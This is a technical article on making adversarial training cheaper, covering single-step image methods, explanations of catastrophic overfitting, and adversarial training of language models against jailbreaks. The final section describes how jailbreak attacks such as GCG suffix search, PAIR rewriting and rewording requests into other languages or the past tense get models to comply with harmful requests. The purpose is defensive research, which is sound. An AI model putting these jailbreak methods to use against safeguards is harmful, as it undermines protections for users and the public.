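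In the longer runs by Wong and colleagues, FGSM-RS was less effective than PGD training, although they concluded that it was as effective. With the same faster training techniques, PGD-7 reached 50.69% robust accuracy in 69 minutes, while FGSM-RS reached 46.06% in 12. FGSM-RS matched only the published PGD model of Mądry and colleagues, which had a different network and was evaluated with a weaker test. The gap also grows with the perturbation budget. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that FGSM-RS falls well behind PGD-10 training at ε = 16/255.

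On ImageNet, FGSM-RS took 12 hours and Free took 52. Their robust accuracy at ε = 2/255 was almost equal (43.4% and 43.3%), but Free's clean accuracy was 3.5 points higher. Again, part of the time saved came from other changes, such as starting with smaller versions of the images.

### Better starting points

Clipping can cancel much of the gradient step in FGSM-RS. Suppose the budget ε is 8 brightness levels and the noise has already raised a pixel value by 6. A gradient step of +10 would bring the total increase to 16, but clipping reduces it to 8, so the gradient contributes only 2. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) explains that N-FGSM, a 2022 method, uses stronger noise and omits the clipping. Noise of up to 2ε followed by a step of ε, for example, can move a pixel value by up to 3ε, so the network trains on some images outside the threat model. N-FGSM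 requires the same amount of computation as FGSM-RS.

An attack can also start from a perturbation that has already worked, since old perturbations are often still harmful after the weights change. *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2019) reuses perturbations from one epoch to the next. FGSM-PGI, from *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), does the same with a single-step attack. It starts each new attack from perturbations stored in earlier epochs, so the steps accumulate over training while each update needs only one attack step.

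Storing a separate perturbation for every training image can take a lot of memory. At four bytes per value, the perturbations take about 0.6 GB for CIFAR-10. For ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million training images, at the common size of 224 by 224 pixels, they would take about 770 GB. FGSM-UAP avoids this by storing a small number of universal perturbations that many images share.

### A controlled comparison

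These results come from different networks and training schedules, so they don't reliably show which method is best. Pan and Yao therefore reimplemented 19 methods that need less compute in one codebase and compared them with PGD training. They used a ResNet-18 for the two CIFAR datasets and a close variant for Tiny-ImageNet. Every method used the same 100-epoch schedule and data augmentation, with no extra data. They kept the checkpoint with the best PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images and repeated each run with three random seeds.

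Several of the strongest methods change the loss or the attack's objective as well as the attack's starting point. NuAT penalises differences between a network's predictions on clean and perturbed images, and LIET removes label information during training to prevent catastrophic overfitting. FGSM-RS-CS adds a penalty on sudden changes in the loss to FGSM-RS. The table shows mean robust accuracy under AutoAttack and its standard deviation across seeds.

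| Method | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) | Tiny-ImageNet (%) | CIFAR-10 time (s) | Tiny-ImageNet memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49 ± 0.15 | 26.90 ± 0.17 | 19.77 ± 0.16 | 7,027 | 4.56 |
| PGD | 44.33 ± 0.08 | 21.44 ± 0.23 | 17.04 ± 0.08 | 6,954 | 4.47 |
| NuAT | 50.10 ± 0.18 | 14.41 ± 3.29 | 10.20 ± 0.44 | 2,937 | 6.58 |
| LIET | 49.99 ± 0.15 | 26.64 ± 0.13 | 19.88 ± 0.09 | 2,605 | 4.61 |
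| FGSM-PGI | 49.89 ± 0.08 | 26.29 ± 0.16 | 19.55 ± 0.11 | 2,647 | 18.57 |
| FGSM-UAP | 49.44 ± 0.14 | 25.84 ± 0.24 | 18.90 ± 0.28 | 2,552 | 4.58 |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 48.64 ± 0.38 | 26.20 ± 0.26 | 18.74 ± 0.11 | 1,824 | 6.64 |
| N-FGSM | 47.77 ± 0.41 | 24.86 ± 0.46 | 18.79 ± 0.08 | 1,941 | 4.56 |
| Free | 44.34 ± 0.17 | 21.76 ± 0.25 | 13.51 ± 0.12 | 1,979 | 4.57 |
| FGSM-RS | 43.09 ± 5.33 | 21.42 ± 2.24 | 16.33 ± 0.67 | 1,902 | 4.56 |
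| Plain FGSM | 37.28 ± 0.30 | 16.62 ± 0.54 | 14.87 ± 3.77 | 1,996 | 4.56 |

NuAT has the best result of any single-step method on CIFAR-10 but does worse than plain FGSM on both harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, its clean accuracy varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 14.39 points. LIET and FGSM-PGI are much more dependable, but FGSM-PGI needs about four times as much memory as plain FGSM on Tiny-ImageNet, and FGSM-MEP-CS needs 21.21 GB. GradAlign, which penalises differences between gradients at neighbouring points, was slower than PGD training on Tiny-ImageNet, taking 35,944 seconds.

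The spread between seeds matters most for methods that sometimes fail completely. ELLE, which encourages the loss to be locally linear, averaged 32.46% on CIFAR-10 with a standard deviation of 25.27 points. Two runs near 47% and one near 3% would give those figures. Under PGD-50, the same calculation gives about 37% for the failed run, so a PGD test alone would have made it look moderately robust. With three seeds, a method that fails once in ten runs could easily appear stable.

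### Do single-step methods match PGD training?

Pan and Yao conclude that well-designed single-step methods "match or surpass" PGD training, but whether they do depends on which PGD result is the baseline. On CIFAR-10, 15 of the 19 methods that use less compute exceed plain PGD's 44.33%, though Free does so by only 0.01 points. None of the 19 exceeds the 50.49% of PGD with weight averaging, which evaluates a running average of the weights instead of the latest ones.

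The paper states that every method used weight averaging, yet it lists PGD with and without averaging as separate rows. Judging by memory use, plain PGD was probably the only method without averaging. It used 0.08 to 0.09 GB less than averaged PGD on all three datasets, even though Tiny-ImageNet needs over three times as much memory overall. Extra copies of the weights would produce this constant difference, since the networks are almost the same size. None of the single-step methods used less memory than averaged PGD, which suggests they used averaging too. If so, averaged PGD is the fair baseline.

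Against that baseline, "match" is roughly right for the best methods, but there is little evidence for "surpass". LIET trails by 0.50 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.26 on CIFAR-100. It leads by 0.11 on Tiny-ImageNet, the only case where a method that uses less compute comes out ahead, but that lead is smaller than the variation between seeds. The ranking also depends on the test. On CIFAR-10, LIET leads by 1.8 points under PGD-50 (55.97% to 54.17%) but trails under AutoAttack.

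LIET takes only 33% to 40% as long to train as averaged PGD. Ordinary training on CIFAR-10 takes an estimated 1,170 seconds; LIET takes 2.2 times as long, and averaged PGD takes 6.0 times as long. For networks of this size, a single-step method therefore removes about three-quarters of the time adversarial training adds. The current record holder on RobustBench, a far larger model, was still trained with a ten-step attack.

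## Why does single-step training sometimes lose all its robustness?

A network trained with single-step attacks can stay robust for many epochs and then lose nearly all its robustness within one. This failure is called catastrophic overfitting, and the training loss doesn't reveal it because the network still resists the one-step attack used in training. Researchers have attributed it to the shape of the loss around each image, the fixed size of the perturbations, attacks that lower the loss instead of raising it, hidden patterns in the perturbations, and a drift in the weights. These explanations overlap considerably, and some describe the collapse without explaining what starts it.

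### The collapse, batch by batch

Training logs usually record robustness once per epoch, too rarely to show how the collapse unfolds. Pan (2026), in the single-author preprint *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at ε = 8/255 and saved the weights every 100 batches. Robustness collapsed between epochs 19 and 21 with each of three random seeds, mostly between two consecutive checkpoints.

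| Measurement | Last healthy checkpoint | 100 batches later |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD-10 | 44% | 11% |
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% |
| Cosine between the training attack's direction and PGD-10's | 0.82 | 0.00 |

A cosine of 1 means two directions are the same, and 0 means they are at right angles. After the collapse, the direction of the training attack was unrelated to that of a stronger attack, which is known as gradient masking. The network was in effect training on easy images, which is probably why its clean accuracy rose.

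Andriushchenko and Flammarion had already recorded the same pattern in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*. Their network's accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while its accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%.

With checkpoints every 25 batches, Pan found that the drop in robustness took about 75 batches. The cosine began to fall earlier and went from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches. The collapse did not show up in a weak multi-step test, PGD-3, where accuracy rose to 86%.

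The network lost robustness on some images earlier than on others. About 16% of the images it had classified robustly failed at least 100 batches before the median image. On these images, the correct class had led the highest-scoring wrong class by a smaller margin from the start. A second network, trained independently, lost robustness on the images in a similar order (a rank correlation of 0.48).

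### A loss surface that bends

FGSM finds the worst allowed perturbation if the gradient is constant throughout the allowed set, as it is for a linear classifier. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how close the gradient is to constant by comparing the gradient at an image with the gradient at a random point within the budget. The average cosine between the two, which they call gradient alignment, fell from 0.95 to 0.05 in the epoch of the collapse. Until then, the average loss under PGD had never been more than 5% above the loss under FGSM, so FGSM's single step had raised the loss almost as much as PGD's many steps.

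Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced catastrophic overfitting in a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters, trained at ε = 10/255. One filter had become a noise-amplifying edge detector, and its weights had grown much larger than those of the other three. On an unaltered image, this filter's output was mostly negative, so most of the units after it stayed off. A little random noise switched nearly half of them on, and the gradient then passed through different parts of the image. Setting this filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, about its level before the collapse. Catastrophic overfitting therefore doesn't require a deep network or many parameters, although they could not find particular filters that caused it in deep networks.

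Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty for misaligned gradients to the training loss:

$$\Omega = \mathbb{E}\left[\,1 - \cos\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y)\right)\right]$$

With this penalty, FGSM training on CIFAR-10 avoided the collapse at budgets up to 32/255 and, in another test, for up to 200 epochs. Training took about three times as long as with plain FGSM, because lowering the penalty requires differentiating a gradient.

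The GradAlign penalty evidently does not guarantee stability. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* that GradAlign collapsed in all three of their runs at ε = 16/255, a budget at which Andriushchenko and Flammarion had found it stable. Different training settings may explain the conflicting results.

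Local linearity also offers a reason why the random start in FGSM-RS helps. A straight-line approximation is better over a shorter distance, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion showed that random noise followed by clipping shortens the perturbation. For d pixel values and a step of size α, its average length is at most

$$\sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon^2}{3} + \frac{\alpha^2}{2} - \frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon}}$$

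and close to this for large images. The usual step of 1.25ε gives 0.89ε√d, the length of a plain FGSM perturbation with a step of about 7/255 instead of 8/255. They therefore trained with plain FGSM at 7/255 and no randomness. With early stopping, this gave 45.35% robust accuracy, compared with 45.60% for FGSM-RS and 36.35% for FGSM with the full step. At a step of 2ε, the formula gives the full length of ε√d, so the benefit disappears. This is the step size at which Wong and colleagues had seen FGSM-RS collapse.

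The random start only shifts the problem to larger perturbations. In the same experiments, it raised the largest ε at which single-step training worked from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was again 0%.

### Fitting one perturbation size

In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues tested a collapsed network, trained at 8/255, with FGSM steps of many sizes, including negative steps, which move the image against the gradient and should make it easier to classify. Accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 and −6/255 but stayed high at 6/255 and −2/255, so a small step could do more damage than a larger one in the same direction. They call this epsilon overfitting. If every training attack moves the full distance, the network can lower its loss at that distance but leave a region of high loss closer to the image.

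Suppose that moving s brightness levels along the FGSM direction changes the loss by 0.4s − 0.06s². The loss peaks at s = 3.3, where it has risen by 0.67, and then falls until, at s = 8, it is 0.64 below its starting value. The full step makes the image easier to classify, although a step less than half as long would have been a serious attack.

To detect such bending during training, the group proposes a measure called PertAlign:

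$$\mathrm{PertAlign} = \cos\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x', y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta, x'+\delta, y)\right)$$

Here x′ is the image after the random start and δ is the attack's step. The measure takes almost no extra computation, because the attack already computes the first gradient and the weight update can supply the second, as in Free adversarial training. For a small step of size α in direction v,

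$$1 - \mathrm{PertAlign} \approx \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\lVert h_\perp \rVert^2, \qquad h = \frac{Hv}{\lVert g \rVert}$$

where g is the gradient at x′ and H is the matrix of second derivatives. The product Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes along the step, and h⊥ is the part of h at right angles to g. PertAlign therefore falls when the gradient turns sideways during the step.

In one FGSM run, PertAlign began to drop at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated. Gradient alignment gave an equally early warning but needs extra passes through the network.

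The training method SORA uses a closely related ratio to set the attack's step size. It divides the slope of the loss at the end of the step by the slope at the start, both measured along the step. In the example above, the slope starts at 0.4 and ends at −0.56, a ratio of −1.4. If the loss is quadratic, the best step is the current one divided by 1 minus the ratio, or 8/2.4 = 3.3 levels, exactly at the peak. In practice, SORA uses

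$$\alpha^* = \min\left(\alpha_{\max},\; \frac{\alpha_0}{1 - r}\right)$$

where r is a running average of the ratio over past batches, α₀ is fixed at 0.02 (about 5/255), and α_max is 2ε. If r reaches 1, the step is α_max. Each pixel value then moves by a random amount between zero and α*.

On CIFAR-10, SORA almost always used the maximum step, so its adaptive rule rarely changed it. On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, the rule adjusted the step throughout training. Removing the rule cut accuracy under PGD-10 on PathMNIST from 45.56% to 17.23%, while removing the random draw for each pixel value cut it only to 45.35%. These figures support matching the step to the curvature more than they support varying the perturbations, which Teymourian and colleagues stress.

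An earlier experiment also counts against variety as the deciding factor. Andriushchenko and Flammarion ran PGD-10 training but forced every pixel value in the final perturbation to exactly +ε or −ε. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for normal PGD-10 training. Perturbations of one fixed size evidently don't destroy robustness if their direction is computed over several gradient steps.

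N-FGSM is harder for Andriushchenko and Flammarion to explain. Teymourian and colleagues point out that N-FGSM's perturbations, with its usual strong noise, are typically about 1.5 times as long as plain FGSM's, yet it is stable on CIFAR-10 at a budget where plain FGSM collapses. Shorter perturbations are therefore not the only protection. Training on heavy noise may flatten the loss, which would still fit the local linearity account. The protection is limited, though, because N-FGSM's robust accuracy on PathMNIST was only 1.90% under AutoAttack.

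### Attacks that lower the loss

In the example with the quadratic loss, the full step produces an abnormal adversarial example, one whose loss is lower after the attack step than before it. Lin's doctoral thesis, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), links the onset of catastrophic overfitting to these examples. A few appear before the collapse, while the network's decision boundary is only slightly distorted. Training on them increases the distortion, which produces more of them. The weight update lowers the loss where it is already low and does little to reduce the higher loss between the original input and the adversarial example.

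Lin's remedy, abnormal adversarial examples regularisation (AAER), adds a penalty when a batch contains abnormal examples. The penalty grows with their share of the batch, the average amount by which the attack lowers their loss, and how much more the attack changes the network's outputs on them than on normal examples. AAER prevented the collapse in Lin's experiments but was less reliable in the benchmark results that Pan reproduces. There, N-FGSM with AAER averaged 8.74% accuracy under AutoAttack on Tiny-ImageNet, with a standard deviation of 11.65 points. Two runs near 2% and one near 22% would give those figures.

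Abnormal examples probably speed up a collapse that has already begun. When Teymourian and colleagues tracked several warning signs through the same run, the share of abnormal examples responded later than PertAlign. This is because the surface has to bend considerably before a full step lowers the loss. In the quadratic example, the slope at the end of the step reverses once the step exceeds 3.3 levels, but the loss does not fall below its starting value until the step exceeds 6.7.

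### The perturbation as a label

FGSM uses the correct label to compute its gradient, so the perturbation can carry information about that label. Zhao and colleagues argue that a collapsed network classifies attacked images partly by this information. They compare this behavior to a backdoor, a hidden response that an attacker plants in a network by adding a fixed pattern, or trigger, to some of its training images. A closer parallel is "unlearnable" data, in which every training image carries a perturbation tied to its label. A network trained on such data learns the perturbations and does badly on clean images. They see catastrophic overfitting as a milder form of this effect, with a weaker trigger.

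This would explain why collapsed networks sometimes classify FGSM examples more accurately than clean images, but a loss surface that bends downward at the full step would explain it just as well. Zhao and colleagues therefore needed a more direct test. They kept a running average of the perturbation directions for each class and added a loss term that pushed each image's perturbation away from its class average. If the network relied on a pattern common to the class, this term should prevent the collapse.

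The added term prevented this loss of robustness in all eight combinations of two single-step methods, two networks and two datasets at ε = 16/255. For example, a ResNet-18 trained with FGSM-RS on CIFAR-10 had a final accuracy under PGD-10 of 33.99% with the term and 0.00% without it. This is good evidence that the term works, but weaker evidence that the proposed trigger causes the loss, because any term that acts on the input gradients may also straighten the loss surface, which could explain the improvement.

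Another of their measurements fits the account poorly. In a stable network, the perturbations for different classes formed separate groups, but in a collapsed network the groups overlapped completely. A strong trigger for each class should have kept the groups separate. Zhao and colleagues reply that the trigger is only a small part of each perturbation, but a trigger that small is hard to distinguish from no trigger.

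The comparison with backdoors did lead to useful remedies. Fine-tuning a collapsed network on clean images for one epoch could make adversarial training stable again, though Zhao and colleagues warn that the collapse tends to recur. They also noticed that collapsed networks contain convolutional weights far from the average size in their layer. Penalizing these outliers kept FGSM-RS stable in all three runs at ε = 16/255, with 36.21% accuracy under PGD-10 at the end of training. An ordinary penalty on large weights did not prevent the collapse.

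The outliers resemble the oversized filter in the four-filter network, but the damage in a deep network seems to be more widespread. Pan restored the earlier values of the weight groups that had changed most in a collapsed ResNet-18. Accuracy under PGD-10 rose from 4.3% to only 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse.

### Drift across a flat training loss

Pan's main question is why training does not repair the damage. A running average of the weights, which many training programs keep anyway, stayed at 44% to 46% under PGD-10 throughout the collapse. Pan moved in a straight line from the averaged weights w̄ to the latest weights w,

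$$w(t) = \bar{w} + t\,(w - \bar{w}), \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

and recomputed the FGSM attack at each point. Along each of the six paths from after the collapse, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level, while the network lost 69% to 77% of its robust accuracy. Gradient descent follows the slope of the training loss, so it has almost nothing to push the weights back.

The 7.5% figure may make the path look flatter than it is. Pan trains with label smoothing, which replaces each correct label with a mixture of all ten classes. At the strength used, even a perfect classifier has a loss above 1.4. If Pan measured the loss with the same labels, a 7.5% change is more than 0.1, which is considerably more than 7.5% of the loss that training could still remove.

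The path is also flat only for the loss on FGSM examples. The loss on PGD examples must rise steeply along it, because the collapsed network misclassifies far more of them. The flat path therefore reflects the same failure of the one-step attack, measured across weights instead of images. It explains well why a collapsed network does not recover.

Weight drift is a less convincing explanation of how the collapse begins. Pan proposes that the noise of training on random batches carries the weights along the flat direction, and that averaging cancels most of this random movement. This explanation depends on the drift having no persistent direction, which Pan concedes is not the case for plain FGSM training, the method used for the measurements. It would also be surprising if noise alone had caused the collapse within the same three-epoch window for every seed.

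Pan's remedy is to reset the weights to their running average when accuracy under PGD-10 on 1,000 held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best value. In healthy runs, the drop never exceeded 6.5 points, and in the first abnormal epoch of a collapse it was always at least 9.6. The timing of the reset is critical. For one seed, the 8-point threshold led to 50.61% accuracy under AutoAttack, but a 10-point threshold delayed the reset by one epoch, when the average was already damaged, and the run ended at 7.94%. Resetting at a fixed epoch rescued the same seed almost as well (49.99%), so the benefit comes from the reset rather than the accuracy check.

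The underlying single-step method also penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. On CIFAR-10, two of four seeds collapsed without the reset rule and none collapsed with it. Accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 50.45% with the rule. But the rule triggered a reset for only one of the four seeds. Another seed that had collapsed without the rule survived with it even though no reset took place, so that difference must be due to chance. Pan acknowledges that four runs without a collapse are consistent with a true collapse rate as high as 53%.

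The reset does not fix plain FGSM training. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 38.34% with the reset, about the same as with weight averaging alone, and 0.00% when the weights were continuously pulled toward their average. The averaged weights themselves deteriorate in these runs, so there is no robust set of weights to return to.

### What starts the collapse?

The most plausible cause is that an attack with one long step lets the network lower its training loss in two ways. It can become robust throughout the allowed set, or it can curve the loss surface so that the step lands on a harmless point. PGD largely prevents the second because it recomputes the gradient at each step. On this view, epsilon overfitting and abnormal adversarial examples are the same curvature, observed along one direction and at one point respectively. A label-related trigger, if one exists, would be a particular way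 of producing that curvature.

Taking more steps helps only if each step is short enough relative to the perturbation budget ε. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that PGD-2 and Free adversarial training also lose their robustness on CIFAR-10, though at larger values of ε than plain FGSM. Shortening the step, penalizing curvature and penalizing abnormal examples can all prevent this, but all three make it harder for the network to benefit from a curved loss surface, so their success doesn't show which explanation is correct.

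The bend develops during training. A newly initialised ResNet-18 has a gradient alignment of 0.85, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion proved that for a very wide single-layer network with random weights it cannot be below 0.5. FGSM therefore works at the start of training. None of the explanations predicts when it will stop working, or on which dataset. On ImageNet, plain FGSM training did not collapse at ε = 2/255 or 4/255. At 6/255, FGSM-RS collapsed after three epochs while plain FGSM did not, the reverse of what happens on CIFAR-10. Andriushchenko and Flammarion lacked the resources to repeat the ImageNet runs with other seeds, so this reversal may be due to chance.

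## Why is adversarial training harder to afford for language models?

Adversarial training needs more computation for language models mainly because the attack has to search through text. A small step along the gradient turns an image into another valid image, but this doesn't work for sentences. An attack may have to run the model thousands of times to find one adversarial prompt, whereas PGD-10 needs only ten forward and ten backward passes for an image. Most newer methods avoid the search by perturbing numbers inside the model. They need far less computation, but the resulting models still comply with some reworded harmful requests and refuse more harmless ones.

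### Why text requires a search

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For each token, it looks up a list of numbers called an embedding, and it uses these embeddings to compute the probability of every possible next token. The gradient shows how to change an embedding to raise the loss, but the changed embedding almost never belongs to a token in the vocabulary, so an attacker who can only type text cannot enter it.

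The attacker's goal is also different, because attacks on image classifiers usually aim for any wrong answer, while attacks on chat models, known as jailbreaks, try to make the model comply with a harmful request it would normally refuse. They do this by raising the probability of a particular harmful reply. The attack does not have to preserve the prompt's meaning. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues write in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) that the model should avoid harmful output whatever the prompt. A common threat model lets the attacker append a fixed number of tokens to the request. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible suffixes of 20 tokens.

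Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a standard attack of this kind, uses the gradient only to suggest promising token changes. It then runs the model on hundreds of candidates, keeps the best and repeats. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) reports that GCG takes 20 minutes on an A100, a data-centre GPU, to produce one prompt for a 7-billion-parameter model.

### Training on searched prompts

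Mazeika and colleagues made GCG fast enough for training by reusing old prompts, an idea they took from Free adversarial training. Their method, R2D2, keeps a pool of 180 adversarial prompts and repeats these steps:

1. Draw eight prompts from the pool and improve each with five GCG steps against the current model.
2. Compute a safety loss on these prompts and a utility loss on ordinary conversations.
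3. Update the weights to lower the sum of the two losses.
4. After every 50 updates, reset a fifth of the pool so that the prompts stay varied.

The objective is

$$\min_\theta \; -\mathbb{E}_{(x,s,h)}\left[\log p_\theta(s \mid \hat{x}) + \log\left(1 - p_\theta(h \mid \hat{x})\right)\right] \; - \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

The first part is the safety loss, where x̂ is the attacked version of a harmful request x, s is a refusal and h is the harmful reply the attack is meant to produce. Training makes the refusal more likely and the harmful reply less likely. The second part, the utility loss, trains the model to give good answers y to harmless requests. Without it, the model could minimise the safety loss by refusing everything.

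Training took 500 updates and 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU hours. Searching from scratch for eight prompts per update, at 20 minutes per prompt, would have taken about 1,300 GPU hours. GCG succeeded on 5.9% of harmful requests against the trained model, compared with about 30% against the next most robust model. The improvement was smaller against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR, in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request.

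### Perturbing the embeddings

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, removed the search altogether. Their attack perturbs the embeddings E(x) of a harmful request directly, even though the result corresponds to no real text:

$$\delta \leftarrow \delta + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_\delta \log p_\theta(h \mid E(x)+\delta)\right)$$

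The attack takes ten such steps and keeps each token's perturbation within a length of ε. For the three 7-billion-parameter models, ε was 5% to 7.5% of the average embedding length. The weight update then lowers a safety loss on the perturbed request, as in R2D2.

There are two versions, CAT and CAPO. CAT keeps the utility loss but replaces log(1 − p(h)) in the safety loss with −log p(h), which gave a better balance between safety and usefulness. The new term can keep improving without limit as p(h) approaches zero, so CAT largely ignores improvement beyond a cut-off. CAPO needs no utility data. It measures how far training has shifted the log odds of the refusal over the harmful reply from their value in the original model, and penalises any difference between that shift and a fixed target. The target was usually 2, a shift that multiplies the odds by about 7.4.

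Xhonneux and colleagues compared the methods by counting forward and backward passes:

| Method | Passes to attack one prompt | Passes in the whole training run |
|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 2,570 | 165,632,000 |
| CAPO | 20 | 552,960 |
| CAT | 20 | 234,000 |

The reported 299-fold saving is the ratio of R2D2 to CAPO, and the ratio for CAT is about 708. Both ratios assume that R2D2 makes 2,000 updates with 32 searched prompts each, but the *HarmBench* paper describes 500 updates with eight. With those settings, R2D2's attacks take about 10.3 million passes, which is still 44 times CAT's total.

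CAT also takes little compute because it attacks only the harmful requests, which make up one-eighth of each batch. By the paper's count, the attack raises the number of passes per update from 140 to 300, roughly doubling the compute. In CAPO, which trains only on harmful requests, the attack multiplies the number of passes by six.

A one-step attack may be enough for adversarial training. After one-step CAPO training, GCG succeeded against Gemma-2B on 7.5% of test requests, compared with 17.5% after ten-step training and 70% before either. Those rates are three and seven successes out of 40 requests, a difference too small to rank the two versions. The same fine-tuning without any attack lowered the success rate by only 2.5 points, so most of the drop came from the perturbations.

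### Why embedding perturbations help against real text

In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) explain why training on impossible inputs can protect against possible ones. They use a theory of in-context learning, a model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt. They analyse a simplified transformer with linear attention. Each prompt contains N labelled examples of a single linear regression task and one more input whose label the model must predict. A matrix W converts each input into an embedding.

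During training, the attacker perturbs the embeddings of the labelled examples by up to ε. In the test, the attacker instead perturbs the raw inputs of the last M examples by up to ρ, a stand-in for an adversarial suffix. Fu and Wang prove that the expected squared error under this attack is at most of order

$$\frac{\left(1 + M\rho^2/N^2\right)\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4 + \varepsilon^4} + \text{constant}$$

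Here the σᵢ are the singular values of W, the factors by which W stretches inputs in different directions. If they stay fixed and the smallest is 1, raising ε from 0 to 1 halves the first term, and raising it from 0 to 2 divides the term by 17. Intuitively, a model that tolerates perturbed embeddings should also tolerate perturbed inputs, because a perturbed input always produces a perturbed embedding.

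The proof makes the protection plausible, but it studies a setting quite different from a real language model. It concerns regression inputs, which, unlike tokens, can change by any amount. It also replaces the training loss with an upper bound that is easier to minimise. The final result is another upper bound, so it doesn't prove that a small ε leaves the model vulnerable, which would require a lower bound on the error.

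The theory also suggests that the singular values should be neither very large nor very small, so Fu and Wang added a penalty to CAT on the variance of these values. On Vicuna-7B, the new method raised the model's win rate against a fixed reference model from 36.7% to 65.1%, but attacks succeeded slightly more often. On Llama-3.1-8B, the win rate fell from 45.7% to 29.7%. The comparison does not isolate the penalty's effect, because the new method lowered the weight on the safety loss from CAT's 0.5 to 0.1, which alone could make a model more useful and less robust. Varying the penalty's strength also had no consistent effect.

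*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) cites theoretical and practical evidence from Fu and colleagues (2025) that training on adversarial suffixes of one length protects against suffixes quadratically longer. Doubling the training length would therefore quadruple the length defended against. The result describes only this growth rate, so training on 5 tokens does not necessarily protect against exactly 25. It suggests that training can use much shorter suffixes than an attacker might, which would reduce the computation needed to search for them.

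### Perturbing hidden activations

Latent adversarial training, or LAT, moves the perturbation deeper into the model. Casper and colleagues and Sheshadri and colleagues developed it in 2024. The model processes the input normally up to a chosen layer l, and the attack then perturbs the hidden vectors H at that layer to make the final output worse. For a classifier f with loss ℓ, the objective is

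$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,\ell(f_\theta(x), y) + \lambda \max_{\|\Delta\| \le \varepsilon} \ell\left(f_\theta(x;\, H_l(x)+\Delta),\, y\right)\right]$$

The first term preserves accuracy on unaltered text, and λ sets the weight of the adversarial term. PGD can find the perturbation without searching through tokens, as it can with embeddings.

He, Lin and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* that the attack's eight PGD steps still take about two-thirds of LAT's computation. They reduce the computation needed for both the attack and the weight update.

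For the attack, He and colleagues remove 25% of the neurons in the model's feed-forward blocks, run PGD on this smaller copy, and apply the resulting perturbation to the full model. They score each neuron by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the loss, and remove those with the lowest scores. The choice of neurons is critical. In a test on Pythia-1.4B, removing neurons by score raised GCG's success rate after training from 26% to 33%, while removing them at random raised it to 95%. Removing half the neurons by score raised it to 89%.

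For the weight update, they freeze the original model and train only a small correction to its hidden vectors:

$$h \leftarrow h + R^{\top}\left(Wh + b - Rh\right)$$

The matrix R selects a few directions in the hidden vector h, and the correction replaces the component of h along them with a learned value, Wh + b. Correcting only the last token does not work well, because attention still carries perturbations into it from earlier tokens. When He and colleagues extended the correction to the last twenty tokens, the success rate of the GCG attack fell from 61% to 26%.

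The combined method uses 29.6% less computation per update than LAT on average and trains only 0.0118% of the model's parameters. The table shows the resulting loss of robustness on IMDB, a set of film reviews that the model must classify as positive or negative. The random tokens attack is a simpler one that tries random suffixes.

| Model | Computation saved per update | GCG success: LAT | GCG success: new method | Random-token success: LAT | Random-token success: new method |
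|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16% | 2% | 15% | 0% | 5% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 41% | 10% | 26% | 6% | 38% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 31% | 14% | 33% | 1% | 14% |

On the largest model, GCG succeeds about seven times as often and the saving is smallest, though He and colleagues call the loss of robustness moderate. Peak memory use fell much more, by 57% to 74%, which may matter more to someone whose GPU would otherwise have too little memory for the training run. The study covers only classifiers, so it does not show whether the method would protect a chat model against jailbreaks.

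### Requests unlike the training data

Even with efficient attacks, the training requests cover only a small part of what people might write. Hu and colleagues point out that a model may refuse a carefully optimised attack but comply when someone translates the same request or puts it in the past tense. *MixAT* (2025) broadens the training attacks by combining adversarial prompts in real text with embedding perturbations, while Hu and colleagues broaden the set of requests.

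Their method, DAT, starts from a harmful reply and works backwards to requests that might lead to it. It uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage, including before the reply. For each type of harmful behaviour, the group generated 1,000 requests, tested them on the target model and kept the 16 most effective. They then ran CAT on the resulting 1,600 requests.

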